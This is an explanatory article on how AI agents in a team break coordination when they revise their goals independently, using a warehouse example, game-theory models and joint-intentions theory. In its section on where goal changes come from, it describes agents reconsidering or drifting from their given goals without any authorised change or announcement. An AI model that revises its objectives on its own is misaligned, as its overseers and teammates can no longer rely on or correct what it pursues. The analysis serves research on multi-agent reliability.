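# How Independent Goal Changes by AI Agents Break Coordination

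## What does it mean for an agent in a group to change its goals?

An AI agent is a computer system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, with some autonomy, to achieve a goal. Many agents now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and use tools such as a web browser or a company's database. A multi-agent system is a set of agents in the same environment whose actions affect how well the others do. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises work by the OECD's expert group, generally uses "agentic AI" only for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

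Agents in a group coordinate by each doing their part on the assumption that the others will keep doing theirs roughly as before. If one agent changes its goal, the others' assumptions about it become outdated, and the group's work can suffer even if the new goal is sensible in itself. This problem, which has no settled name, can also arise when several agents change their goals at about the same time without telling each other.

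### Three agents in a warehouse

Imagine a kitchenware warehouse where one agent picks items off the shelves, a second packs them into boxes, and a third assigns the boxes to vans for shipping. The owner wants orders to arrive quickly and unbroken, and those outcomes are the agents' goals. A plan is the means an agent chooses to reach them, such as the picker's route through the aisles, the packer's choice of padding, or the shipper's loading order.

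An agent that wants both speed and care needs a way to trade one for the other. A priority weight is a number that sets how much one aim counts relative to another in the agent's choices. Suppose the picker can work in two ways, each with invented marks out of ten for speed and for care. If the weight on speed is *w* and the weight on care is 1 − *w*, the score of each way of working is *w* times its speed mark plus (1 − *w*) times its care mark.

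| Way of picking | Items per hour | Speed mark | Care mark | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: fragile items kept apart | 60 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Fast: everything in one heap | 100 | 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

The picker works carefully at a weight of 0.5 and fast at 0.6, switching at five ninths (about 0.56). Below that point the weight can move a long way, say from 0.3 to 0.55, without any visible effect, so a teammate that watches only the picker's behaviour would notice nothing for weeks and then see a sudden change. A language-model agent usually has no such number written down, so the weight only describes the pattern in its choices.

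Suppose first that the picker has no teammates and hands items over a counter to customers. If its weight on speed rises to 0.6, the queue gets shorter and a few more plates get chipped. An owner with a long queue might well be content with that.

The same change causes problems in the team, where the packer and the shipper each handle 60 items an hour. The packer uses thin padding because fragile items have always reached it separately. After the change, 100 items an hour arrive in a heap. The packer falls behind by 40 items an hour, or 320 over an eight-hour shift, and the 60 it does pack each hour include wine glasses that have lain under frying pans. The warehouse ships no faster than before and breaks more items. The packer has made no error, since its plan suited the way the picker used to work. A single agent doing all three jobs would have applied its new weight to the later steps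 too, and would have had no reason to pick faster than it could pack.

### New goals, new plans and old differences

Goal revision is a change in what an agent is trying to achieve or how much weight it gives each of its aims. An agent that keeps its goal but changes its method is replanning, as when the picker finds an aisle blocked and takes another.

Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012), in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, illustrate the difference between abandoning a goal and changing how to achieve it. In their example, a purchasing agent has $1,700 and wants both a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop that may cost the full $1,700, and the printer will cost at least $300. The agent can give up one of the purchases, which abandons a goal, or switch to a cheaper laptop and buy both. Shapiro and colleagues prefer the switch.

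The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A picker that speeds up may have found a better route, or it may now give less weight to avoiding breakage. The difference shows only when speed and avoiding breakage conflict. For example, a picker that has only found a better route will still slow down for a crystal vase.

A goal change can also make finished work wrong. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) contrast older research on plan repair, where the environment changes and the goal stays fixed, with the case of a user who changes the goal while the agent is working. They argue that the damage from such a change depends on which completed actions the agent can undo. The agent can delete a file it created, but it can only follow up a sent email with a correction, and it can do nothing about a settled payment. (Their term "priority shift" means a change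 in the order of execution, which is closer to replanning than to a change of weights.) In the warehouse, the packer can reopen a box to improve its padding, but not after the parcel has reached the customer.

Both kinds of change differ from a third situation, in which the agents never had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) studies teams whose agents each serve a different user but share a resource, such as a calendar or a computing budget. These teams often fail to coordinate. Such results show how differing goals can affect a group, but they can't show what happens when an agent changes its goal after the others have made plans that depend on it.

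### Where a change of goal comes from

Sometimes the change is an authorised instruction, as when the owner tells the picker that speed comes first until the holidays are over. Single agents already have trouble with requests that change midway. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 181 web tasks in which the user adds a requirement, replaces one, or replaces one only if some condition holds (overnight flights become acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more). The models fully completed between 28% and 43% of the tasks. These low scores don't measure the harm done by revision alone, because many of the tasks are long and demanding, and delivering the requirements midway had mixed effects.

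In a team, it also matters which agents have heard about a change. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authoritative objective, which is the goal set by whoever is entitled to set it, from the objective each agent is currently pursuing. Changing the authoritative objective does not by itself change what any agent pursues. The owner's message to the picker is legitimate, but the packer still doesn't know about it.

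An agent can also reconsider its goal on its own. For example, the picker might see that breakages have been rare this month and customers keep complaining about late parcels, and conclude that it should give speed more weight. Its reasoning may be good, but the authoritative objective has not changed, and nobody else has seen the reasoning.

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour moves gradually away from the goal it was given, without any decision or announcement. The picker, for example, sets things down a little less gently each week, so the change can't be dated to any particular week. Experiments have tested whether language-model agents drift in this way.

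Finally, a sub-goal or a role can replace the goal it was meant to serve. The shipper's job is to keep the vans on schedule, because punctual vans help orders arrive on time. If the shipper comes to pursue only the schedule, it will send a van out on time even when half an order is still on the bench.

The source of a goal change affects what the rest of the team can learn about it. The picker could forward the instruction it received, and an agent that has reconsidered its goal could announce its decision. An agent whose goal has drifted has no decision to announce, and one whose sub-goal has taken over may report in good faith that it is pursuing the original goal. A rule that agents must declare their changes would therefore catch the first two kinds of change far more reliably than the others.

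### Changing independently

Here, agents change their goals independently when none consults the others or knows that the others are changing too. Their changes can still be statistically correlated. For example, the picker, the packer and the shipper might all read the same complaint about late parcels and give speed more weight that same afternoon. Each would have made the same change, but would still plan as if its teammates had that morning's goals.

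*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes how agents can cause harm when each optimises its own measure of success, with no explicit coordination and no prior knowledge of the others. In one of its models, each agent pushes the system by an amount too small to do damage alone, but the combined pushes carry it past a point where further effort works against the agents' own goals. The agents keep the same goals throughout, so the model is about uncoordinated action in general and applies to goal revision only by extension.

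### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals that cannot all be fully met, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The paper's example is the German petrol market, where adopting price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations.

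To show that agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules of the road. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards. Both copies still had the goal of letting the ambulance through and differed only in how they pursued it. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but they see a continuing risk when decisions must be made in a split second.

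Their strict definition of miscoordination requires identical preferences, which is demanding for any team. Manheim's looser definition also covers clashes between agents whose goals are merely compatible, so it suits the warehouse better. When only the picker moves to 0.6, its goal no longer quite matches the packer's. Yet the result is bad by both agents' weights, because the same number of items leave and more of them break. Both would do better if the picker slowed down, so this is still miscoordination.

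Suppose the packer now moves the other way, to 0.4, after a run of returned parcels, and the whole line must run either fast or carefully, with the marks in the table. The picker scores the fast line higher, by 7.6 to 7.2, while the packer scores the careful line higher, by 7.8 to 6.4. No setting gives both agents what they want most, so they have grounds for conflict. Two modest changes, each made for a decent reason, have moved the team from one category to the other.

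Different categories of failure need different remedies. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its action and the rest follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Once the agents' goals have diverged unnoticed, this method is no longer guaranteed to work, but the agents may keep relying on it. Collusion is less relevant to this subject because it is a problem of too much coordination.

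### What theory says about the lone agent

Computer scientists developed formal accounts of how a single agent changes its goals well before language models. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) give an agent a ranked list of goals that may conflict. Starting from the top, the agent keeps each goal that it could still achieve together with those already kept, given what it knows. It marks the others inactive without deleting them, and repeats this process after every event.

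In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order, and knows that the PhD is incompatible with either of the other two. It starts out pursuing wealth and happiness, but then goes bankrupt. Wealth is now impossible, so the PhD becomes active, and happiness, which clashes with the PhD, becomes inactive. The agent has stopped pursuing happiness even though it neither achieved nor dropped that goal, and happiness was still possible.

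This is a virtue in an agent on its own, since it always pursues the best set of goals available. But if a partner were counting on the third goal, the agent would drop it because of an event that concerned only the first. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge a trade-off between optimising one's goals and staying committed to them. They contrast their agent with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human intentions, which persist because people do not reconsider everything all the time. Theories of teamwork go further and describe joint commitments, which are goals that team members hold together and may drop only under agreed conditions.

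A ranked list is also coarser than a set of weights. No amount of a lower goal makes up for losing a higher one, and an agent can adopt or drop a goal but cannot give it slightly more weight than before. It is therefore not obvious how such a theory would represent drift. To handle sub-goals, Khan and Lespérance suggest storing each one with its parent as a single combined goal, so that an agent that drops the parent drops the sub-goal too.

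*Goal Change*, by Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, models the authorised instruction. Its agents adopt a goal on request, provided it does not contradict one they already have, and keep it until the same requester cancels it. After a cancellation, the agent works out what its goals would have been without the request, then reapplies any later requests. The rule is crude in that an owner's request gets no precedence over an earlier, conflicting request from someone else. The theory also assumes that every agent is aware of every action, including requests and cancellations. A packer would therefore always know what the owner had told the picker, which removes much of the difficulty a real team would face.

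Research on groups also has gaps. Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) lists teammates that learn or adapt over time among the cases the field usually leaves out. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) still describes differing goals among teammates as underexplored, although fixed goals like these are a simpler case than goals that change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) lists risk management for multi-agent systems among the practices still being researched.

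Few experiments change a goal inside a working team, so understanding what independent goal changes do to a team requires drawing on teamwork theory, game theory, reinforcement learning (in which agents learn from rewards) and tests of language-model agents. Kim and colleagues ran one such experiment, but they scheduled the changes of objective from outside the team. In their main comparison of remedies, each team had one language model and two teammates that followed fixed scripts.

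## How can changes that are each reasonable break the group?

A change of goal is reasonable here if the agent has a good reason for it, given what it knows. For example, the picker has a good reason to give speed more weight after reading many complaints about late parcels. A group of agents can still fail when each agent's changes are reasonable. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, observe that where nobody is in charge, trouble can emerge as "the collective effect of locally reasonable decisions".

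Simple models show at least five ways that individually reasonable changes can break a group. Their numbers are invented unless they come from a named study, so the models show how a failure works and what it depends on, but not how often it happens in real teams.

### Gaps and overlaps

Suppose the picker, the packer and the shipper all check every order for broken glass. The owner complains that orders are slow, and each agent works out that one check would be enough. Each is right, but none knows what the others have concluded, so none knows whether it should keep checking.

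If each of *n* agents independently keeps the duty with probability *p*, the chance that one particular agent keeps it while the rest drop it is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* agents could be the one that keeps it, so the chance that exactly one does is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). This chance is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, which gives the following results.

| Agents | Best *p* | Exactly one keeps the duty | Nobody does | Two or more do |
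|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

So even if the three warehouse agents hit on the best possible *p*, there is a 30% chance that nobody checks the glass.

The result depends on the agents being interchangeable and on overlapping checks having a downside. If the packer has a standing role as the checker, its *p* is 1, the others' is 0, and the problem goes away. If extra checks have no downside, each agent can keep checking with a probability of 0.9, and all three then drop the duty only once in a thousand times. Independent decisions help here. Without independence, three copies of the same software that read the same complaint may well reach the same conclusion, and then either everyone checks or nobody does.

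In an example from Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge's *Intentions in Equilibrium*, two agents, Alice and Bob, each want one of two parking spaces near their office. A space is worth 100 to either of them, and parking costs 10 in the easy space and 25 in the awkward one. If each ignores the other, both head for the easy space, which holds one car. The two arrangements that put them in different spaces would both work, and both are Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

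A situation like this is called a coordination game. It has several equilibria, and agents do well only if they all play their part in the same one. Alice can work out both equilibria and still not know which one Bob has in mind. Established teams usually solve this with habits and roles, which an unannounced change of goal disrupts.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose all *n* agents must keep a shared priority, and each abandons it with a small probability *e* in any period. Over *t* periods, there are *nt* chances for an agent to abandon it, so the priority survives with probability (1 − *e*)^(*nt*). With *e* = 0.01, ten agents and ten periods, that probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A single agent with the same *e* would keep the priority for ten periods with a probability of about 0.90.

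For the team to match the lone agent, each member would have to abandon the priority only about once in a thousand periods, a tenth as often as the lone agent does. So an agent that looks dependable when tested alone may not be dependable enough for a team of ten.

This calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs a lapse. If an agent that abandons the priority has a 50% chance of returning to it in each later period, any one agent has the right priority about 98% of the time, and all ten have it together about 82% of the time, however long the job runs. The calculation also assumes that lapses are independent. If all ten agents always lapsed together, the whole team would keep the priority as often as a single agent does.

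Harm can also accumulate without any agent abandoning anything, as in Manheim's model of small actions that do damage only in combination. In a variant of that model, the agents are collaborating but cannot see one another's contributions, so none knows when to stop. For example, ten agents might handle an order in sequence, with 15 minutes to spare before the van leaves. If each gives care a little more weight and takes two extra minutes, the first seven changes do no harm, but the eighth, though identical, makes the order miss the van.

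### Doubt about who will take part

Suppose a team task pays 10 if every member joins and nothing otherwise. Each agent also has a private task that pays 4 for certain, and it can do only one of the two. An agent gives weight *w* to the team's payoff and 1 − *w* to its private one. If *q* is its confidence that all the others will join, joining is worth 10*wq* and the private task is worth 4(1 − *w*). It joins only if *q* is at least 0.4(1 − *w*)/*w*.

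With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the agent needs to be only 40% confident in the others to join the team task. At *w* = 0.3, it needs to be 93% confident. Below two sevenths, or about 0.29, even certainty would not be enough, so it stays out whatever the others do. An agent that has moved from 0.5 to 0.3 still prefers a successful team task to its private one, but it can tolerate much less doubt about the others.

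If everyone knows that every weight is above two sevenths, everyone joining is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, because an agent that joins alone gets nothing. Doubt about the weights can push a team from the good equilibrium to the bad one.

Suppose three agents all have a weight of 0.5. Each then learns that its teammates may have revised their goals, and now knows only that a teammate's weight is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. Weights below 0.29 make up 14% of that range, so the chance that a given teammate joins is at most 86%, and the chance that both do is at most 73%. An agent that is 73% confident that both will join needs a weight of at least 0.35 to join. The others can work this out too, so agents with weights between 0.29 and 0.35 will also stay out, which lowers everyone's confidence again.

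| Step | Lowest weight that still joins | Chance that a given teammate joins | Chance that both teammates join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 6 | above 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

By the sixth step, no agent joins the team task, even though all three may still have their original weights. If they do, each does a private task worth 2 to it instead of the team task, which would have been worth 5.

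The chain runs to the end only under certain conditions. Some possible weights must be so low that an agent would stay out whatever the others do, since otherwise nobody has a reason to withdraw first. If the weights could lie only between 0.4 and 0.6, everyone could safely keep joining. The team must also be large enough. In a team of two with the same range of 0.2 to 0.8, the chain stops at a weight of about 0.35, and roughly three quarters of possible teammates still join. Finally, the agents must reason several steps ahead about one another's reasoning. An agent with a weight of 0.5 that stopped after three steps would still join, so in this case thinking further ahead doesn't help the team. Agents that can watch each other leave don't need this long reasoning, because one visible withdrawal makes the rest give up.

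*Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) concludes that even systems designed with a single overall goal can face public-goods problems, in which everyone benefits from a contribution no matter who makes it. Such problems usually come from conflicting incentives, but the paper shows that limits on what agents know can also cause them.

### Corrections that overshoot

Two agents share two tasks, labelling and sweeping, and both have been labelling. Each notices that nobody is sweeping, gives sweeping more weight and switches to it. Now nobody is labelling, so both switch back, and they keep switching together forever. Each change is a sensible response to the previous round.

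If the agents move one at a time, one move solves the problem. The first agent switches to sweeping, and the second sees that both tasks are covered and stays where it is. The agents can also each flip a coin to choose a task, and stop once they land on different ones. Each round has a one-in-two chance of success, so this takes two rounds on average and works within five rounds 97% of the time. The chance per round is the same as for a pair of agents sharing a duty, but here the agents can see the result and try again.

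The same swap can happen when a pair has more than two tasks. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied two players who share one payoff, with a random value for each combination of actions. In every round, both players switch to whatever would have been best against the other's last action. If they have enough actions, they almost always end up alternating between two combinations, and they get there within about ten rounds at least 95% of the time. If either player kept its action while the other switched, they would reach a Nash equilibrium. In simulations with three or more players, the group usually settled on one combination.

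In larger groups, outdated information has much the same effect. In the late 1980s, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman modelled a population of agents choosing between two resources, such as two computers that slow down as they get busier. In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman describe the model with an equation in which *f*, the fraction of agents using the first resource, changes at the rate α(ρ − *f*). Here α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, and ρ is the probability that an agent prefers the first resource when it reconsiders.

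The probability ρ depends on how much agents gain from each resource, which depends on how many agents are using it. With accurate and current information, agents move until they gain equally from both resources. In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, this happens when three quarters of them use the first resource. If the information is old, agents keep arriving at a resource after it has filled up, and then they all leave late too, so the fraction *f* swings back and forth, sometimes chaotically.

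Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, measured how outdated information affected service quality in a simulation with 20 agents and two resources, each of which gave worse service the fuller it was. Average quality was 9.6 with current information, 9.1 when the information was 50 time units old and 7.6 when it was 100 units old. They then had each resource reject requests at random, more often when it was busy. This raised quality at the 100-unit delay back to 9.6, but the resources rejected 66% of requests and completed about a tenth fewer.

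The more strongly a group reacts to deviations, the less delay it can tolerate. Suppose a group near its balance point corrects deviations at a rate *b*, using information of age Δ. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies a classical result that the deviation dies away only if *b* times Δ is below π/2, or about 1.57. A group with a correction rate of 0.2 per hour can therefore tolerate information almost eight hours old, but at a rate of 0.5 per hour the limit is only about three hours.

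Itkin also simulated 240 agents facing an institution that is slow to punish them. Agents that reacted immediately to the latest signal were perfectly stable with no delay, but at delays of eight steps or more, 96% of their runs swung out of control. This never happened with agents that had fixed policies. Agents that learned from experience lost control in 66% of runs at a delay of 20, though they were often unstable even without a delay. Slow punishment differs from teamwork, but the simulation suggests that the danger comes from reacting quickly to outdated signals.

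Speed has benefits, however. In *Stability conditions for agents pursuing individual goals under uncertainty*, Billard and Riedmiller (1995) analysed agents whose goals may change as they interact. They found that the settings that produce a system's best result also make it more vulnerable to delay, but that agents can achieve both optimality and stability if they communicate enough. Large adjustments can cause instability even without delay. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes a simple congestion game in which larger learning steps turn steady behaviour into regular swings and eventually into chaos.

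Most of these agents have fixed goals and change only their means, so the results are about replanning. Youssefmir and Huberman come closer to goal revision. They built on a remedy from Hogg and Huberman's *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), in which agents gradually adopt whichever strategies perform best. The population becomes more varied, its members stop moving in step, and the swings die out. In one of Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, each of 5,000 agents could change its strategy, which was how strongly it preferred one resource over the other.

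The group did settle, but sudden bursts of instability kept interrupting the calm. When a group is calm, all the strategies perform equally well, so nothing keeps the mix of strategies fixed. As agents independently change their preferences, the mix drifts at random until it no longer keeps the group stable. A burst follows, the strategies start to perform differently again, and the agents' switching restores stability. In a version where 2,000 agents chose among information delays instead of preferences, faster switching made the bursts more frequent but shorter.

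### When no combination is stable

Taking turns helped the labelling and sweeping agents because they had an arrangement to settle on. Agents with a single shared payoff always have one. An agent moves alone only if this raises the shared payoff, and with a finite number of combinations the payoff can't keep rising forever. The moves therefore stop at a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium may be a poor one, and the team could leave it only if at least two agents moved together.

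Monderer and Shapley developed this argument for a wider class of games, called potential games. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single function shared by all the agents, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. The agents' payoffs can differ as long as such a function exists. When one agent revises its goal, there may no longer be one.

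Suppose the picker and the packer each choose between two benches. The picker always wants to drop items where the packer is working. The packer gives weight *w* to being at the same bench as the picker, which makes the handover quick, and 1 − *w* to having a bench free of new arrivals. When *w* is above 0.5, the packer wants to match the picker, and there are two stable arrangements, with both agents at bench 1 or both at bench 2.

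If the packer's weight then falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the packer moves away whenever the two are at the same bench, and the picker follows whenever they are apart. No pair of fixed choices is stable any longer, so the agents keep moving even if they take turns. If both agents had made the same change, both would prefer separate benches, and there would again be two stable arrangements.

An equilibrium still exists if the agents choose at random. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) includes a game with the same pattern, in which the equilibrium strategy is to pick each action half the time. The picker and the packer would then meet at the same bench only half the time.

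Grant and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with Alice, who wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, and Bob, who wants to go only if Alice does. Their theory concerns intentions, the courses of action an agent has committed to. Intentions are in equilibrium when no agent would benefit from replacing its own while the others keep theirs, but such an equilibrium may not exist.

Even where one exists, agents may not be able to recognise it, because what another agent will do depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. In another of their examples, Bob is ill and works for Alice, who would like a holiday if he is well enough to staff the office. Bob believes a cheap homeopathic remedy will cure him and plans to take it. Alice doesn't believe in the remedy. If she assumes Bob shares her view, she will expect him to take antibiotics and recover. She will then go on holiday, and the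 office will be closed because Bob is still ill.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) collects formulas for how common stable combinations are when two players have *n* actions each and payoffs are random. If the players share one payoff, the average number of stable pairs is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), which is about 5.3 for ten actions. If their payoffs are unrelated, the average is 1, and large games have a 37% chance of having no stable pair. If their payoffs are directly opposed, the average is only about 0.0001 for ten actions.

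These players had different goals from the start, so the figures compare teams before and after a complete change of goals, but not at the stages in between. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) covers some of those stages. For each combination of actions, the second player has the first player's payoff with probability *p* and an unrelated one otherwise. For any *p* above zero, players who take turns reach a stable pair of actions with high probability, provided that they have enough actions to choose from. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) shows that when payoffs are wholly unrelated, players who take turns in large games often repeat a cycle of actions instead of settling. So agents whose goals have moved apart may need only a little overlap to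 settle on a stable pair of actions, as long as they have many more options than the two benches in the earlier example.

### When independent change does no harm

Independent changes are safe when the agents' tasks are separable, meaning that no agent's best choice depends on what the others do. The picker that served customers over a counter had a separable task. If a team's result is the sum of its members' separate results, a change by one agent affects only its own share. The ten agents each abandon their priority with probability 0.01 per period. If their tasks are separable, the owner can expect about nine of them to be on course after ten periods, instead of facing a 63% chance that the whole job has failed.

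Tasks that look separable may not be, usually because they draw on a common resource. In another of Manheim's models, agents with identical goals bid against each other for shares of a fixed resource. Whatever they spend on bidding can't go toward using the resource, and they would all be better off if they had agreed to bid less.

Small changes also often do little damage. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) models vehicles that each give some weight to their interaction with every other vehicle. If both vehicles in every pair give their interaction the same weight, the vehicles are playing a potential game. If they don't, a potential built from the average weights still approximates every vehicle's interests, with an error at most proportional to the total mismatch in weights. The benches fit this pattern, since at a weight of 0.45 the packer gains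 only 0.1 by moving away from the picker, and even a slight penalty for moving would keep it where it is.

Changes also do less harm if they are rare enough for the other agents to adjust in between. Suppose a team needs five rounds to readjust after any change. If ten agents each revise their goals once in 1,000 rounds, a change happens about every 100 rounds and the team spends around 5% of its time readjusting. If each agent revises its goals once in 100 rounds, the team spends up to half its time readjusting.

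Recent research on learning in games with changing payoffs supports this idea, with conditions. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, show that suitable learning agents track a moving equilibrium, of a looser kind than Nash's, if the share of rounds with a change shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In one example, two sellers choose between a high and a low price. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price, and the low price becomes the better choice for both sellers. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the high price in the first half but failed to settle on the low price in the second. Crippa and colleagues also show that if an agent's method allows for fewer changes than its payoffs undergo, a gap between behaviour and equilibrium can persist,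 even if the other agents respond perfectly.

A long memory is one reason for such failures. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) examines agents that learn from averages over their whole history. If the payoffs change after 1,000 rounds, such an agent needs another 9,000 before the old rounds make up only a tenth of its average. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives past results exponentially less weight as they age, and identifies conditions under which agents with opposed interests can then follow a moving equilibrium.

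Agents may be able to handle even frequent changes if they can predict them. In *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2025) describe a game whose payoffs alternate between two patterns every round. The payoffs change so much that standard guarantees for changing games become useless, but an agent that has noticed the alternation knows exactly what comes next. Capitaine and colleagues prove that agents that make only a limited number of prediction errors can do about as well as in a game that never changes. A picker that gives speed more weight every December would therefore cause far less trouble than one that does so without warning.

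In most of this research, payoffs change for outside reasons, such as a shift in the market. The mathematics would be much the same if an agent's payoffs changed because its goal had changed. But a warehouse owner needs more than agents that follow an equilibrium, because it was also an equilibrium when every agent in the earlier example turned to its private task. Slow change also doesn't help if it is invisible, as when the picker gradually puts more weight on speed but doesn't yet behave differently.

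Finally, a team can absorb changes if it has spare capacity. In the example with ten agents and ten periods, the job had a 0.37 probability of success when all ten had to keep the shared priority. If the team has eleven agents and needs only ten of them, the probability rises to 0.72. With twelve agents, it is 0.90, about the same as for a single agent working alone.

In *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model*, Tennenholtz and Moses describe a boat that takes at least two people to row. Alice and Bob want to reach one place across a lake, and Chris wants to reach another. All three can row to Chris's destination first, and Alice and Bob can then row on to theirs. If Alice can no longer row, Bob is stranded once Chris gets off. A fourth passenger going to the same place as Alice and Bob solves the problem, because there are then enough rowers even if any one of the four drops out. The extra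 rower would also cover for a passenger who changed their mind about where to go, but not for two who changed their minds for the same reason. A spare agent that runs on the same model and reads the same messages as its teammates may therefore add less safety than it would if the agents changed their goals independently.

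## What must an agent do before it drops a shared goal?

Under theories of teamwork, an agent may leave a shared goal only for certain reasons, and it must then make sure its teammates know. The best known of these is joint intentions theory, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes set out in formal logic in *On Acting Together* (1990). *On Acting Together* and Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) both contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the signs, with a convoy, where they are doing something together.

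### Why separate intentions are not enough

In Levesque and colleagues' example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that it has forgotten where B lives, the arrangement doesn't stop it from speeding away. If B recognises its street, it can pull over to enjoy the view without telling A why.

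The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens. When A takes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. B may even keep driving a failing car because it fears A would misread a stop.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues start with a single agent that has a persistent goal *p*. The agent believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* has been achieved, that *p* is impossible, or that *q*, its reason for wanting *p*, no longer holds.

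Replacing "believes" with "mutually believes" in the rule for a single agent isn't enough to make it work for a team. If one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, it has to give the goal up, so the goal is no longer shared even though the team doesn't yet mutually believe it is impossible. Letting the goal lapse whenever mutual belief fails is no better, because any uncertainty about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

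Their solution is to ask slightly less of each member. A team has a joint persistent goal *p*, for the reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true eventually.
3. They continue to mutually believe that each member has *p* as a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that *p* has been achieved, that *p* is impossible, or that *q* no longer holds.

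An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has privately concluded that *p* is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) adds that an agent must also try to establish mutual belief when it privately learns that the goal is irrelevant because *q* no longer holds.

Suppose the warehouse team is jointly committed to sending out an order today, because the customer wants it. The picker finds that the last item is out of stock. It can stop searching at once, but it must tell the packer and the shipper that the order can't go out. Until it does, they are entitled to assume that it is still looking or about to report.

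Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint commitment gives each member an individual commitment to the same goal. An agent also can't leave just because it suspects that a teammate has left, or that the teammate suspects it of leaving. This would block the chain of doubts in which three agents all abandoned a team task even though their weights had not changed, because that chain depends on agents withdrawing when their confidence in the others falls.

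### Changing one's mind is not a reason to leave

A member can't end a joint commitment just because it would now rather do something else, since that isn't one of the three accepted reasons. If the picker decides that a different order matters more, it still has to carry on with the first, because that order is unfinished and possible, and the customer still wants it. Khan and Lespérance's lone agent would be a poor member of such a team because it always switches to the best set of goals available.

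In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest that it would be better to let an agent's priorities change and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. But they were discussing a single agent's commitment, and their definition for teams does not include this exception.

A team could use the condition *q* to avoid this problem by making its commitment depend on every member still ranking the goal first. A change of preference would then be a reason to end the commitment, and under Tambe's version the agent would have to announce it. But any member could then end the team's work by changing its mind. The condition *q* is better suited to authorised revisions. If *q* is that the owner wants the order shipped, a cancellation makes *q* false, and whichever agent hears of it first has to tell the rest.

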